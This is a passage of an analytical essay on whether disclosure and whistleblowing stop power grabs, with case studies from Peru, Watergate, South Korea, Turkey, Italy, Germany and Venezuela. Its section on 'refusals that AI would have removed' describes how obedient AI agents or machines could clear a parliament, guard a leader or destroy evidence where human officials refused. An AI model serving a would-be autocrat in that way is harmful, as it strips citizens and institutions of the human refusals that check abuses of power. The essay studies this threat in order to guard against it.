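The plotters might also respond by parading their robots or arresting a few opponents to show that resistance is hopeless. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) models a ruler who can send a costly signal before people decide whether to attack. When people have poor information, a bigger signal can deter them from attacking a strong ruler, but it hurts a weak one. When they have precise information, a bigger signal adds to the ruler's costs without changing what people believe. Reliable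 facts about what the plotters can and cannot do would therefore make such displays less useful to them.

But accurate news can also persuade people to surrender. A whistleblower who reveals that ten thousand drones obey the chief executive shows every soldier at the same time how dangerous it would be to resist. The effect might be different if the disclosure also included evidence that the drones cannot fly for more than a day without a particular maintenance unit. The soldiers would then know that the group could fall, and the members of that unit would know that everyone was waiting to see what they did.

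## Political cases in which disclosure helped to stop the wrongdoers

Political cases are a better guide to an AI-backed power grab than Theranos or Volkswagen, because a president who abuses power usually commands the police and soldiers who would have to enforce a judgment against him. Disclosure helped most in Peru in 2000 and in the American Watergate scandal of 1972–74, where recordings turned a leader's own allies against him. In Turkey in 2016, a secret tip-off made plotters launch a coup before they were ready. South Korea's president announced martial law on television in 2024, so the public learned of it without a leak. All of these wrongdoers were also short of allies or armed force, so some might have failed even without disclosure.

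### Peru, 2000

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990. Two years later he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections later resumed, but his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, secretly paid the people who were supposed to hold the government to account. Montesinos made people sign receipts for their bribes and filmed many of them taking the money, so that he could ruin anyone who turned against him. The films could have ruined Fujimori too, which made it hard for him to dismiss Montesinos.

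*How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what Montesinos paid for each kind of support. He paid politicians less than $300,000 a month in total and judges about $250,000, although the figure for judges is partly a guess. He paid television channels more than $3 million a month. The most popular channel alone received $1.5 million, five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

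The difference came mainly from how many of each Montesinos needed. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. If one of the 69 opposition members asked for too much, Montesinos could try another. He paid 12 to join the president's party, which gave it two more votes than it needed, so no single member could threaten to destroy the majority. He paid five more to stay where they were as informants. He had similar choice in the courts, because three of the five Supreme Court judges could decide a case, and he could sometimes steer a sensitive case in the lower courts to a friendly judge.

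He could pay one politician or judge in place of another, but he needed every widely watched television channel. If a single one refused to cooperate, it could broadcast to the whole country what the others were hiding, however much he had paid them. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what silence was worth to the government.

The owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap, because the channels were deep in debt and should have been cheaper to bribe than healthy businesses. They think Montesinos also feared television more than Congress or the courts, because a broadcast could make his crimes common knowledge among millions of people.

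The government could silence a channel by force, but it faced a backlash when it did. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped the channel's main owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders. Crowds protested in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned the government's interference with the press.

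#### The tape

Montesinos had not bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. He may have thought it too small to matter. He may also have been unable to buy it, because it belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that the same family had controlled since 1898.

On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, showed reporters in a Lima hotel a videotape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to switch to the president's side. Nobody has established how the tape left Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned that they would fall with him. But Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and Kouri claimed on television that the money was a personal loan, which probably drew more attention to the tape. The channels he had bribed then broadcast it too. McMillan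 and Zoido suggest that by then too many people had heard about the tape for the owners to ignore it.

Two days after the press conference, Fujimori announced new elections in which he would not stand, and promised to shut down the intelligence service. Montesinos soon fled to Panama. In mid-November the opposition took control of Congress. The head of the cabinet, Federico Salas, had been taking $30,000 a month from Montesinos. *The Permanent Coup* (2019) recounts that on 19 November Salas told the press that Fujimori, who was in a hotel in Tokyo, was resigning.

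The government fell 66 days after the disclosure. Both men lost their positions and the means to return to them. A Peruvian court sentenced Fujimori much later, in 2009, to 25 years in prison for killings and kidnappings.

#### What else had weakened the government

Fujimori was in trouble before anyone saw the tape. Judges had overridden the constitution so that he could run for a third term, and international observers widely condemned the election, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. His opponent, Alejandro Toledo, boycotted the second round and led huge demonstrations. Economic growth, which had averaged 4 per cent a year in the 1990s, averaged only 1.2 per cent from 1998 to 2000.

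Fujimori took office for the third time in July despite the protests. Newspapers had reported abuses throughout the campaign without bringing him down. Some new event was needed to make a weak government collapse, and the tape fits better than anything else that happened that September.

The tape set President Fujimori against his intelligence chief, Montesinos, and showed everyone on the payroll that Montesinos could no longer protect them. The 12 members of Congress he had bought brought Fujimori's party up to 63 seats, so losing three would end its majority. The spare votes had protected Montesinos against one greedy politician, but not against several who wanted to leave at once.

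The army might still have kept Fujimori or Montesinos in power. Montesinos had placed his allies in its senior posts, and many Peruvians feared that they would stage a coup on his behalf. But a week after the tape appeared, the commanders publicly supported Fujimori's decision to hold elections. In late October a lieutenant colonel, Ollanta Humala, led a small mutiny to demand that Fujimori leave office. Most of the army neither joined the mutiny nor fought to keep Fujimori in office. Nobody can tell whether soldiers would have fired on crowds to protect such a publicly disgraced government, because Fujimori never ordered them to.

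*The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* (Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila, 2019) partly attributes the government's collapse to electoral and institutional rules that the regime had kept. Fujimori had left in place a Congress that could lawfully replace him, so his opponents did not have to create a new authority during the crisis. Disclosure probably caused the government to fall when it did, but it might have achieved much less against a leader who had permanently abolished Congress.

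### Watergate, 1972–74

On 17 June 1972, police in Washington arrested five burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. One was the security chief of President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. The case is relevant because Nixon used the government's powers to protect himself from investigation and remained commander-in-chief throughout. However, he had won his first election lawfully and was not trying to overthrow the state.

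Six days after the Watergate arrests, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to ask the FBI to drop its inquiry, on the false grounds that the investigation would endanger national security. His aides also arranged payments to keep the burglars quiet. In October *The Washington Post* reported that the burglary was part of a much larger campaign of political spying and sabotage. Nixon won 49 of the 50 states a month later, so the early disclosures had done him little harm with voters.

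The Watergate cover-up began to fail in March 1973, when one of the burglars, James McCord, told the trial judge that witnesses had lied and that defendants were under pressure to stay silent. Nixon's closest aides resigned in April. In May the Senate began televised hearings, at which his former lawyer, John Dean, described the president's part in the cover-up. Nixon denied it, so the public had to decide which man to believe. On 16 July, a former aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed that a hidden system recorded conversations in the president's office. Investigators could now check Dean's account if they obtained the tapes.

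Nixon refused to release the White House tapes. In October he ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding them. Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the third-ranking official in the department, dismissed Cox the same evening. A great public outcry led Nixon to agree within days to give up some of the tapes, and to accept a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who soon asked for more.

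On 24 July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over recordings of 64 conversations. All eight judges who heard the case agreed, including three he had appointed. Over the next six days a House committee approved three articles of impeachment, with six of its 17 Republicans supporting the first. On 5 August Nixon released the transcript in which he approved the plan to use the CIA. The committee's other Republicans then said they would also vote to impeach him. Two days later senior Republicans told Nixon that fewer than 20 senators would support him. He needed 34 to avoid conviction, and he resigned on 9 August.

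#### Which step removed his means

The decisive evidence against Nixon came out because the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his White House tapes, but the order didn't remove him from power. The court had no troops to enforce it, and he could have disobeyed or destroyed the tapes. He complied largely because Congress was ready to act if he refused, and open defiance would have made his removal almost certain.

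Nixon lost his means of staying in office when Republican senators turned against him. As long as 34 senators stood by him, the Senate could not remove him, whatever the evidence. He lost those votes because of a White House tape, which proved that he had obstructed the investigation from its first week. It also showed his defenders that he had deceived them, which gave them their own reason to abandon him. He resigned four days after the transcript came out, but nearly 26 months after the Watergate burglary.

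A sceptic could reply that Nixon had already lost. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and could start inquiries whenever they liked. His vice-president had resigned in October 1973 over unrelated bribes, inflation was above 10 per cent, and his approval rating had fallen from about two-thirds to about a quarter. The House Judiciary Committee had approved articles of impeachment before any of its members had seen the final transcript.

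Given these facts, the House would probably have impeached Nixon even without the final tape. Conviction in the Senate was much less certain, because the Democrats were well short of the 67 votes they needed. Earlier disclosures caused much of Nixon's unpopularity, so his loss of allies is only partial evidence against the claim that exposure brought him down. Without the final tape, he would probably have served out his term, though badly weakened.

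Courts convicted dozens of Nixon's associates, but Nixon escaped punishment because his successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned him a month after he resigned. Nixon apparently never tried to use the army to stay in office, though his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried enough in the last days of his presidency that he reportedly told commanders to check any unusual White House order with him.

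### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television at 10:28 pm on 3 December 2024. A decree then banned political activity, including meetings of the National Assembly. But under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly can require the president to lift martial law. To force Yoon to do so, 151 of the 300 members had to reach the chamber and vote for it.

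About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, and some members climbed over the walls, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. More than 200 soldiers entered the grounds around midnight. South Korea's Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered troops to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside", according to the English text of the ruling in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). He had also telephoned the head of the national police six times. The defence minister had told a military intelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the leaders of political parties.

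The soldiers broke windows to get into the main building, but they did not clear the chamber. Parliamentary staff barricaded the doors with furniture, while crowds outside obstructed military vehicles. Shortly after 1 am, about two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law, 190 members, including several from his party, voted unanimously to end it. His cabinet lifted it at about 4.30 am, after six hours.

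The court concluded that the quick vote was possible only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The special forces commander testified that he was ordered to drag members out but did not do so, and a colonel testified that he told reinforcements to wait before a bridge. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, also credits opposition lawmakers who moved fast and members who voted across party lines.

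#### What the announcement did

Yoon's broadcast made the suspension of politics common knowledge, so no whistleblower had to reveal it. Pictures of soldiers at the parliament soon made the violation plain. The constitution set out the remedy, so legislators knew where to go and citizens knew whom to help.

In the late summer of 2024, opposition politicians said publicly that the government was preparing for martial law, and officials dismissed the claim as made up. The warnings may have helped lawmakers react faster in December, but they did not deter Yoon from declaring martial law.

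Part of the scheme was secret. Two courts have convicted Yoon on charges that he sent drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, around October 2024 to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. North Korea complained about the drones at the time, but South Korea's military would not confirm that it had sent them. The North's accusation was largely accurate, but few South Koreans would have taken the word of a government they had good reason to distrust over that of their own army.

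The rival explanation, that Yoon had too few allies before he began, is strongest here. Opposition parties held 192 seats in the Assembly, and the leader of his own party denounced the declaration of martial law that night. Disclosure could not have turned the Assembly against him, because he never had its support. He also needed soldiers who would act against legislators without hesitating, and he did not have them. Most of the soldiers had no warning of what he wanted from them.

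#### The courts

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024. His bodyguards turned investigators away from his residence on 3 January 2025, but most offered no resistance when police returned on 15 January and detained him. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April.

In February 2026 a court sentenced former South Korean President Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty again on appeal in October (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

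In another case, South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for former president Yoon in July 2026, and that sentence is final. He had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsified the official proclamation and used his security force to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December 2026, an appeal court reduced his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*). His former defence minister also received 23 years.

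### Turkey, July 2016

A group of Turkish officers planned to seize power at 3 am on Saturday 16 July 2016, when most people would be asleep. The government says they were followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied any involvement.

At about 2.20 pm on the Friday, a major arrived at the headquarters of the national intelligence service. His commander had ordered him to fly that night. The commander had also said that he would seize the service's director, Hakan Fidan, by helicopter and that there would be much bloodshed. The major knew only his own part in the plan, but he told investigators that there might be a coup, according to his testimony in Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish major says he notified intelligence agency of possible coup attempt*.

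Fidan alerted the head of the armed forces, General Hulusi Akar. At 6.30 pm Akar ordered all military aircraft to stay on the ground and tanks to stay in their bases. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?*, the plotters realised from the order that someone had given them away, and they brought the start forward to about 9 pm. Their men captured Akar in his own office. Neither Akar nor Fidan had warned the president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, while they were checking the report.

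#### Did the tip-off make the plotters start early?

Disclosure very probably did help to stop the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. *The Night That Shook a Nation* (Kilford, 2018) gives this explanation and times the plotters' launch messages at 9.21 pm. Al-Monitor (2016), which had a reporter in Ankara that night, gives the same explanation and adds that the plotters chose to go early rather than call the operation off. Both accounts rely heavily on Turkish officials and prosecutors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

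The timing of the raid on Erdoğan's holiday hotel offers some separate support. Helicopters carrying commandos arrived at 3 am, the hour in the original plan, which suggests that the unit had never changed its timetable, though Kilford notes that it may simply have been late. Erdoğan had left at 1.15 am, which doesn't fit his claim that the commandos would have caught him if he had stayed another 15 minutes.

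The plotters also had reason to hurry because they expected a purge of suspect officers in August. The Middle East Institute reports the theory that this decided the date. But a purge weeks away would not explain why they moved the start six hours earlier on the day.

#### How much the early start mattered

Kilford thinks the early start was the main reason the coup failed. At 9 pm ordinary people were awake, and Friday traffic in Istanbul slowed the troops. The change confused some plotters, while others waited to see who would win. The plan had been for an officer to visit Akar at home at 2.30 am, ask him to lead the coup and arrest him if he refused. Other teams were to capture Erdoğan and Fidan, but the early start left both men free.

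In *Turkey*, Esen and Gumuscu (2017) stress other causes. They point out that mid-level officers led the coup without the top generals, and that it met more resistance than any earlier Turkish coup. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, the ruling party contacted 105,000 members within half an hour, and thousands of people kept the tanks from leaving their base. Local authorities in Istanbul blocked roads with about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers. All three opposition parties in parliament condemned the coup. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) likewise argues that plotters outside the chain of command could not assemble enough force.

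The shortage of senior commanders would have hurt the plotters at any hour. The crowds depended more on the timing, because far fewer people would have read a text message at 3 am. The tip-off therefore helped to make the popular resistance possible, so the two explanations do not really compete. Nobody can say how a coup at the planned time would have ended. The plotters might have captured the president and still found most of the army against them.

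The tip-off was private and did not stop the coup by itself. Public statements later that night also helped. Erdoğan appeared by phone, which showed that he was free, and at 12.52 am the army commander in Istanbul, General Ümit Dündar, said on television that the general staff was not behind the coup. His statement contradicted the plotters, who had just claimed to speak for the entire armed forces.

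#### The right person to tell

An earlier Turkish officer had tried to expose a plot and failed. In 1957 Major Samet Kuşçu told his superiors about a secret group that wanted to overthrow the government. He went on trial with eight officers he had accused. The judge acquitted the eight and sent Kuşçu to prison for two years. All eight took part in the successful coup of 1960.

The major who reported Turkey's 2016 coup plot went outside the army to the national intelligence agency. Its director, Hakan Fidan, was one of the plot's targets, so he had good reason to take the major seriously. In 2015, staff officers had given a warning within the army, telling Hulusi Akar's predecessor as chief of the general staff that a faction might attempt a coup, but he did not investigate because he had no firm proof.

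The coup collapsed within about twelve hours, but 240 civilians, police and loyal soldiers died. Erdoğan then used the victory to gain more power. Esen and Gumuscu report that by early October the government had dismissed or suspended more than 100,000 officials and imprisoned almost a third of them. In 2017 voters narrowly approved a stronger presidency.

### The refusals that AI would have removed

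A pilot was able to betray Turkey's coup plotters because they needed pilots to carry out their plan. An autonomous helicopter could have gone to seize Fidan without anyone telling a reluctant major to report for duty. The tip-off would then have had to come from someone else, and fewer people could have given it. The plotters also lacked skills that AI could supply. In the messages translated in Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016), an officer urgently asks for air force technicians because the men who had seized a control centre could not cut off the broadcasts themselves. Some troops gave up their weapons rather than shoot civilians, although others did shoot.

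South Korea's outcome would have been the most likely to change if Yoon had had obedient machines. He would have needed only a few hundred to empty one building in less than two and a half hours. Embarrassment would not have slowed them, and if they took orders directly from him, no commander could have declined to pass his order on. The legislators' courage would not have mattered if they had been unable to hold the vote. Machines could also have kept guarding Yoon's residence in January after his bodyguards gave up.

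With AI, fewer people in Peru would have known Montesinos's secrets. He employed staff to transcribe the news around the clock, a bookkeeper to track his income, and others who could get into the room where he kept his tapes. Software could do most of that work, which would make a tape less likely to reach the opposition. AI could not have made *El Comercio*'s owners accept money to stay quiet. Montesinos needed legislators and broadcasters because he wanted Peru to look like a democracy. A loyal automated army would have let him drop the pretence, close Channel N and ignore Congress.

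Nixon depended on officials for much of his cover-up, and several of them refused to help or stopped helping. The CIA's deputy director at first asked the FBI to limit its inquiry, but within weeks he refused to do more. The head of the tax agency received a White House list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's opponent and locked it away instead of investigating them. AI agents that followed the president's instructions might have done both jobs, and perhaps destroyed the White House tapes before anyone asked for them.

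No machine could have replaced the Republican senators, because the constitution gave them the votes. But a vote to convict removes a president only if the people with weapons treat him as removed. In 1974 they would have done so, and Nixon knew it. If the army had consisted of machines that obeyed only him, Schlesinger's warning to its commanders would have made no difference.

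## Political cases in which disclosure did not stop the wrongdoers

Disclosure failed to stop the wrongdoers in Italy in 1924, Germany in 1931, Turkey in 2013 and Venezuela in 2024, even though no machines had replaced soldiers, judges or police. The evidence was good in most of these cases, and in Venezuela it was about as strong as evidence of election fraud can be. Exposure can therefore fail for reasons other than weak evidence or obedient machines.

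### Italy, 1924–25

King Victor Emmanuel III made Benito Mussolini prime minister of Italy in October 1922, as armed Fascists marched on Rome. Mussolini led a coalition at first. A 1923 law gave two-thirds of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies to the leading list of candidates if it won at least a quarter of the votes. In April 1924, after a violent campaign, the government's candidates won 374 of the 535 seats.

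On 30 May Giacomo Matteotti, the secretary of a moderate socialist party, denounced the violence and intimidation in a speech to the Chamber. On 10 June a group of Fascists abducted him in Rome and killed him. Witnesses had noted the number plate of the kidnappers' car, and police arrested the group's leader, Amerigo Dumini, two days later. Within a fortnight an investigating judge had ordered the arrest of prominent members of Mussolini's circle.

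Many Fascists left the party. Mussolini gave up the interior ministry and replaced the head of the police, and his government looked close to collapse. But on 26 June the Senate, whose members the king appointed for life, backed him by 225 votes to 21.

#### The walkout and the king

The next day most opposition deputies announced that they would stay away from the Chamber until the government restored the rule of law. Their protest became known as the Aventine Secession, after the hill to which the common people of ancient Rome had once withdrawn. The deputies hoped that public disgust would persuade the king to use his constitutional power to dismiss Mussolini, and they did not plan a revolt.

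The king was therefore the essential supporter, and he did nothing. The government still had the support of a large majority in the Chamber and almost the whole Senate. The king also feared that dismissing Mussolini might start a civil war between the army and the Blackshirts, the Fascist militia. He reportedly told visitors that the two houses of parliament were his eyes and ears. If he meant it, the walkout was a mistake, because it left him with a Chamber in which hardly anyone spoke against the government.

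Returning to parliament would not have given the opposition a majority, since about 107 government deputies would have had to change sides. But some of Mussolini's allies were wavering. Giovanni Giolitti, a former prime minister, went into opposition in November, and regular debates might have given others a reason to follow him. The Communists returned that month, while the other parties that had left argued about whether to do the same.

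New disclosures did not change the king's mind. The discovery of Matteotti's body near Rome in August renewed public anger. Mussolini's former press chief, Cesare Rossi, had written a memorandum blaming Mussolini for attacks on opponents. Ivanoe Bonomi, another former prime minister, took it to the king, and an opposition newspaper published it on 27 December.

On New Year's Eve 1924, a group of Mussolini's own Blackshirt commanders also confronted him and demanded that he crush the opposition. On 3 January 1925 he told the Chamber that he alone took the "political, moral and historical responsibility" for what had happened, and dared the deputies to prosecute him, but none did. In the following days the government closed opposition clubs and confiscated newspapers. In November 1926 the Chamber stripped 123 of the absent deputies of their seats.

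Mussolini had not admitted ordering the murder, and historians still disagree about whether he gave the order. A court convicted three of the killers in 1926, but an amnesty soon freed them.

#### Did exposure hasten the dictatorship?

The scandal over the murder of the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti probably pushed Mussolini toward dictatorship. In the spring of 1924 he was still governing through parliament, and some historians think he was considering an offer to moderate socialists. The scandal made losing office far more dangerous for him, because the next government might put him on trial. The Blackshirts feared that he would sacrifice them to save himself. Rossi's memorandum, which accused Mussolini directly, appeared only a week before the speech of 3 January 1925 that began the dictatorship.

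However, Mussolini may have been heading for dictatorship anyway, since the electoral law, the party militia and the beatings of opponents all came before Matteotti's murder. If so, the scandal mainly affected when the dictatorship came. It also left him weak for nearly seven months, during which the king could have removed him. The king had the same legal power in July 1943, when he dismissed Mussolini and had the police arrest him. Conditions were very different by then, because the Allies had landed in Sicily and leading Fascists had voted against Mussolini.

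The disclosure was dangerous because it put Mussolini at risk of prison but left him his office and his armed men. He had both a reason to act quickly and the means to do so.

### Germany, 1931

In 1931 the Nazi Party was the second-largest party in the German parliament but had no part in the national government. In August of that year, Werner Best, a judge and party member in the state of Hesse, drafted decrees for the party to issue after a communist uprising. The SA, the party's paramilitary force, would take over the state, lock up political opponents in concentration camps, and shoot officials who went on strike and people who kept their weapons. Everyone over 16 would have to work to eat. Best excluded Jews from the work, so they would have received no rations.

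The papers became known as the Boxheim documents, after the farm where Hessian Nazis met. Wilhelm Schäfer, who had attended some of the meetings, quarrelled with Best and left the party. On 25 November he gave the documents to the Frankfurt police. Hesse's interior minister, Wilhelm Leuschner, ordered searches that confirmed the papers were authentic, then passed them to the press.

#### How the authorities reacted

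Newspapers from communist to conservative protested. But the chief Reich prosecutor, Karl Werner, announced the next day that the violent measures were directed only at a possible communist revolt, not at the present government. He stressed that he had not ordered the searches. The justice ministry agreed with him, arguing that high treason required an intention to overthrow the government and that a plan to fight communists who had already overthrown it did not qualify.

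The chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, later wrote that he had encouraged Werner to play the affair down. Brüning governed mainly by emergency decree, which required President Paul von Hindenburg's signature. Hindenburg's term was about to end, and Brüning wanted the Nazis' cooperation in keeping him in office. The interior minister, Wilhelm Groener, hoped to "tame" the party by drawing it into lawful politics. A treason case would have wrecked both plans. Both failed anyway, and Hitler ran against Hindenburg the following spring.

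The party changed its explanation as evidence emerged. Its newspapers first called the documents forgeries. On 27 November Hermann Göring assured Groener that the leadership had nothing to do with them, and a week later Hitler told foreign journalists that a party with 15 million potential voters had no need to break the law. The party suspended the members who had taken part in the Boxheim discussions, and an internal inquiry found nothing. On 9 December Hitler forbade members, on pain of expulsion, to discuss how the party might seize power. He remained friendly with Best in private.

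Germany's highest court tried Best for high treason and acquitted him in October 1932 for lack of evidence. Two days before Schäfer went to the police, the same court had sentenced the left-wing editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for publishing an article about Germany's secret military aviation.

#### How much the documents proved

The disclosure was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Best was a minor figure, and Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, had dismissed his drafts as a young fool's joke. Historians also disagree about whether the plan was really meant as a response to a communist uprising. Christian Striefler thinks it was, while Best's biographer Ulrich Herbert thinks the uprising was a pretext that let the right present a dictatorship as self-defence. A prosecutor would have had to prove that it was a pretext. People plotting an AI-backed takeover could use the same defence,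 for example by describing plans to take over a government's computers as a precaution against a foreign attack.

The Nazis' share of the vote in Hesse still rose after the disclosure, from about 37 per cent ten days before it to 44 per cent when the state voted again in June 1932. The economic depression was increasing their support everywhere, so the documents may have lost the party some votes even though its total share grew.

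Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, 14 months after the disclosure. Four weeks later the Reichstag, the parliament building, burned. The government blamed the communists, suspended civil liberties and began putting opponents in concentration camps. Best had been right about the pretext and the camps, though he had not expected the party to take office lawfully first. Schäfer was shot dead in July 1933.

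The army and most of the police still obeyed the government in 1931. The state was therefore stronger than the plotters when it learned of their plans, but the government did not want to act.

### Turkey, December 2013

On 17 December 2013 police in Istanbul detained dozens of people in a bribery investigation, including the sons of three cabinet ministers, the head of the state-owned Halkbank, and Reza Zarrab, a gold trader. Prosecutors suspected a scheme to evade American sanctions on Iran. Police reported finding $4.5 million at the banker's home, much of it in shoeboxes. The three ministers resigned on 25 December. One of them, Erdoğan Bayraktar, said the prime minister had approved everything he had done and should resign too.

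Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the target of the 2016 coup attempt, was Turkey's prime minister in 2013. Nobody accused him that year of trying to overthrow the state, but the case is useful because the people investigating his government also worked for it.

#### Moving the investigators

Within days the government had replaced Istanbul's police chief and reassigned many senior officers. It also began requiring police to tell their superiors about their operations, so ministers could learn of a raid before it happened.

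On 25 December a prosecutor, Muammer Akkaş, ordered a second round of detentions, which newspapers expected to reach Erdoğan's family. Police officers in Istanbul refused to carry out the order, and Akkaş was removed from the case. People who study coups usually hope that officers will refuse orders, but this refusal protected the government, because the government had just appointed those officers.

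A single decree removed 350 police officers from their posts on 7 January 2014. Over the following months the government dismissed or reassigned thousands of police and hundreds of judges and prosecutors, and a new law gave it more control over judicial appointments. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, suspended the police rule within a week, and the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the new law in April. But by then other people had taken over the corruption files, and the court rulings did not remove them.

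#### Recasting the disclosure as a plot

Erdoğan called the investigation a "judicial coup" and blamed it on foreigners and a "parallel structure" of followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. The government later blamed Gülen for the 2016 coup attempt as well.

Part of this was plausible, since Gülen's followers held many posts in the police and courts, and their alliance with Erdoğan had broken down shortly before the raids. But investigators with a political motive can still be right about the bribes. By talking about the investigators, Erdoğan gave his supporters a way to admit that something odd was going on without deciding whether the ministers had taken bribes.

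In February 2014 somebody posted recordings on YouTube in which Erdoğan appeared to tell his son Bilal to get rid of tens of millions of dollars. He said they were fakes. A state research body later supported his claim, though outside experts called its report unscientific. In March the government blocked Twitter and then YouTube, shortly before local elections. The ruling party won about 43 per cent of the vote, up from 38 per cent five years earlier. The result fits the evidence on party loyalty, although many voters probably cared more about the economy or their own mayor.

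Several members of parliament left the party in protest, but it still held 320 of the 550 seats. Another 45 would have had to leave to end its majority, whereas in Peru the loss of three members would have been enough.

Prosecutors dropped the main case against 53 suspects in 2014. In January 2015 parliament voted not to send four former ministers to trial. But in 2018 a court convicted ten of the police officers who had run the investigation for their role in the December operation.

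#### What a foreign court could do

American agents arrested Zarrab in 2016 when he came to the United States on a family vacation. He pleaded guilty and testified that he had paid a Turkish minister more than $50 million in bribes. He was cooperating in the hope of a lighter sentence, so his testimony is not neutral evidence, but a New York jury convicted a Halkbank executive in January 2018. Prosecutors charged the bank in 2019.

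A foreign court therefore heard in public much of the evidence that Turkish prosecutors had abandoned. But it had no power over who governed Turkey, and in 2026 the American government agreed to drop the case against the bank. A plotter's opponents can't count on a foreign authority to keep up the pressure once its own government wants something else.

### Venezuela, 2024–26

Venezuela's electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won the election of 28 July 2024 with about 52 per cent of the vote, against 43 per cent for Edmundo González. González stood in place of the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado, because the government had barred her from running. The council blamed a cyberattack for delays and never published results from individual voting machines.

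The opposition had prepared for this. Each voting machine printed a tally sheet when voting closed, and party witnesses could take a copy. Volunteers collected the copies, scanned them and put them online within days. According to these sheets, González had won 7.44 million votes (67 per cent) and Maduro 3.39 million (30 per cent).

#### How good the evidence was

The sheets came from more than 80 per cent of the country's roughly 30,000 voting machines and recorded about 11.1 million valid votes. If they covered exactly 80 per cent of all votes, about 2.8 million would be missing. González led by nearly 4.1 million, so he would have won even if every missing vote had gone to Maduro.

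The Associated Press decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 of the sheets, covering 79 per cent of the voting machines. It counted 6.89 million votes for González on those sheets alone, nearly half a million more than the council had given Maduro nationwide. A United Nations panel found that a small sample of the sheets had the security features of genuine ones. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the election at the council's invitation, also concluded that the sheets were authentic and that González had won. An exit poll had given him 65 per cent of the vote.

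All these checks relied on sheets that the opposition had collected, because there were no official machine-level results to compare them with. Maduro's allies called the sheets forgeries. The council could have exposed a forgery by publishing its own figures, but it never did. The country's highest court, which the government controlled, confirmed Maduro's victory in August without releasing the figures either.

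Most whistleblowers have to find evidence after the event. The system the Venezuelan opposition used produced tens of thousands of matching records before anybody knew there would be a dispute, and the opposition copied them before the government could interfere. It is hard to think of a disclosure with stronger evidence.

#### Why the generals mattered more

Two days after the vote, the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, declared the armed forces' loyalty to Maduro. Security forces suppressed protests across the country. At least 23 people died, and the government announced more than 2,000 arrests. On 5 August González and Machado appealed to soldiers and police to side with the voters and promised guarantees to those who did their duty. In response, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of both. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term on 10 January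 2025.

Soldiers stayed loyal even though they had guarded the polling stations and many could have seen the local count for themselves. Senior officers ran state companies and shared in the profits from oil, mining and food imports. Some faced criminal charges in the United States and might have gone to prison under a new government. Military counterintelligence watched the ranks for disloyalty, so it was dangerous for officers to ask one another what they planned to do. They could not learn this from the tally sheets, which showed only how Venezuelans had voted.

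The Venezuelan opposition also had no institution it could act through. South Korea's legislators could vote to end martial law, and Peru's Congress could choose a new president. But Maduro's allies held Venezuela's legislature, electoral council and courts, so soldiers who wanted to obey the law had nobody in office in Caracas to give them a lawful order against him.

#### After Maduro

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, more than 17 months after the opposition published the sheets. The sheets had helped persuade the United States and other foreign governments that González was the rightful winner. But the United States justified the operation mainly with drug charges and did not put González in office. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president.

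Rodríguez has promised internationally observed elections and a new electoral authority, and American-backed talks aim for a transition in 2027, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Delcy promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero evita fijar una fecha* (2026). Machado's return to the country made setting a date more urgent, La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) noted in October. That month the two sides agreed in principle to hold a presidential election, but it could slip to 2028 (Péchy, *Venezuela e oposição concordam em realizar eleições presidenciais com apoio dos EUA*, 2026).

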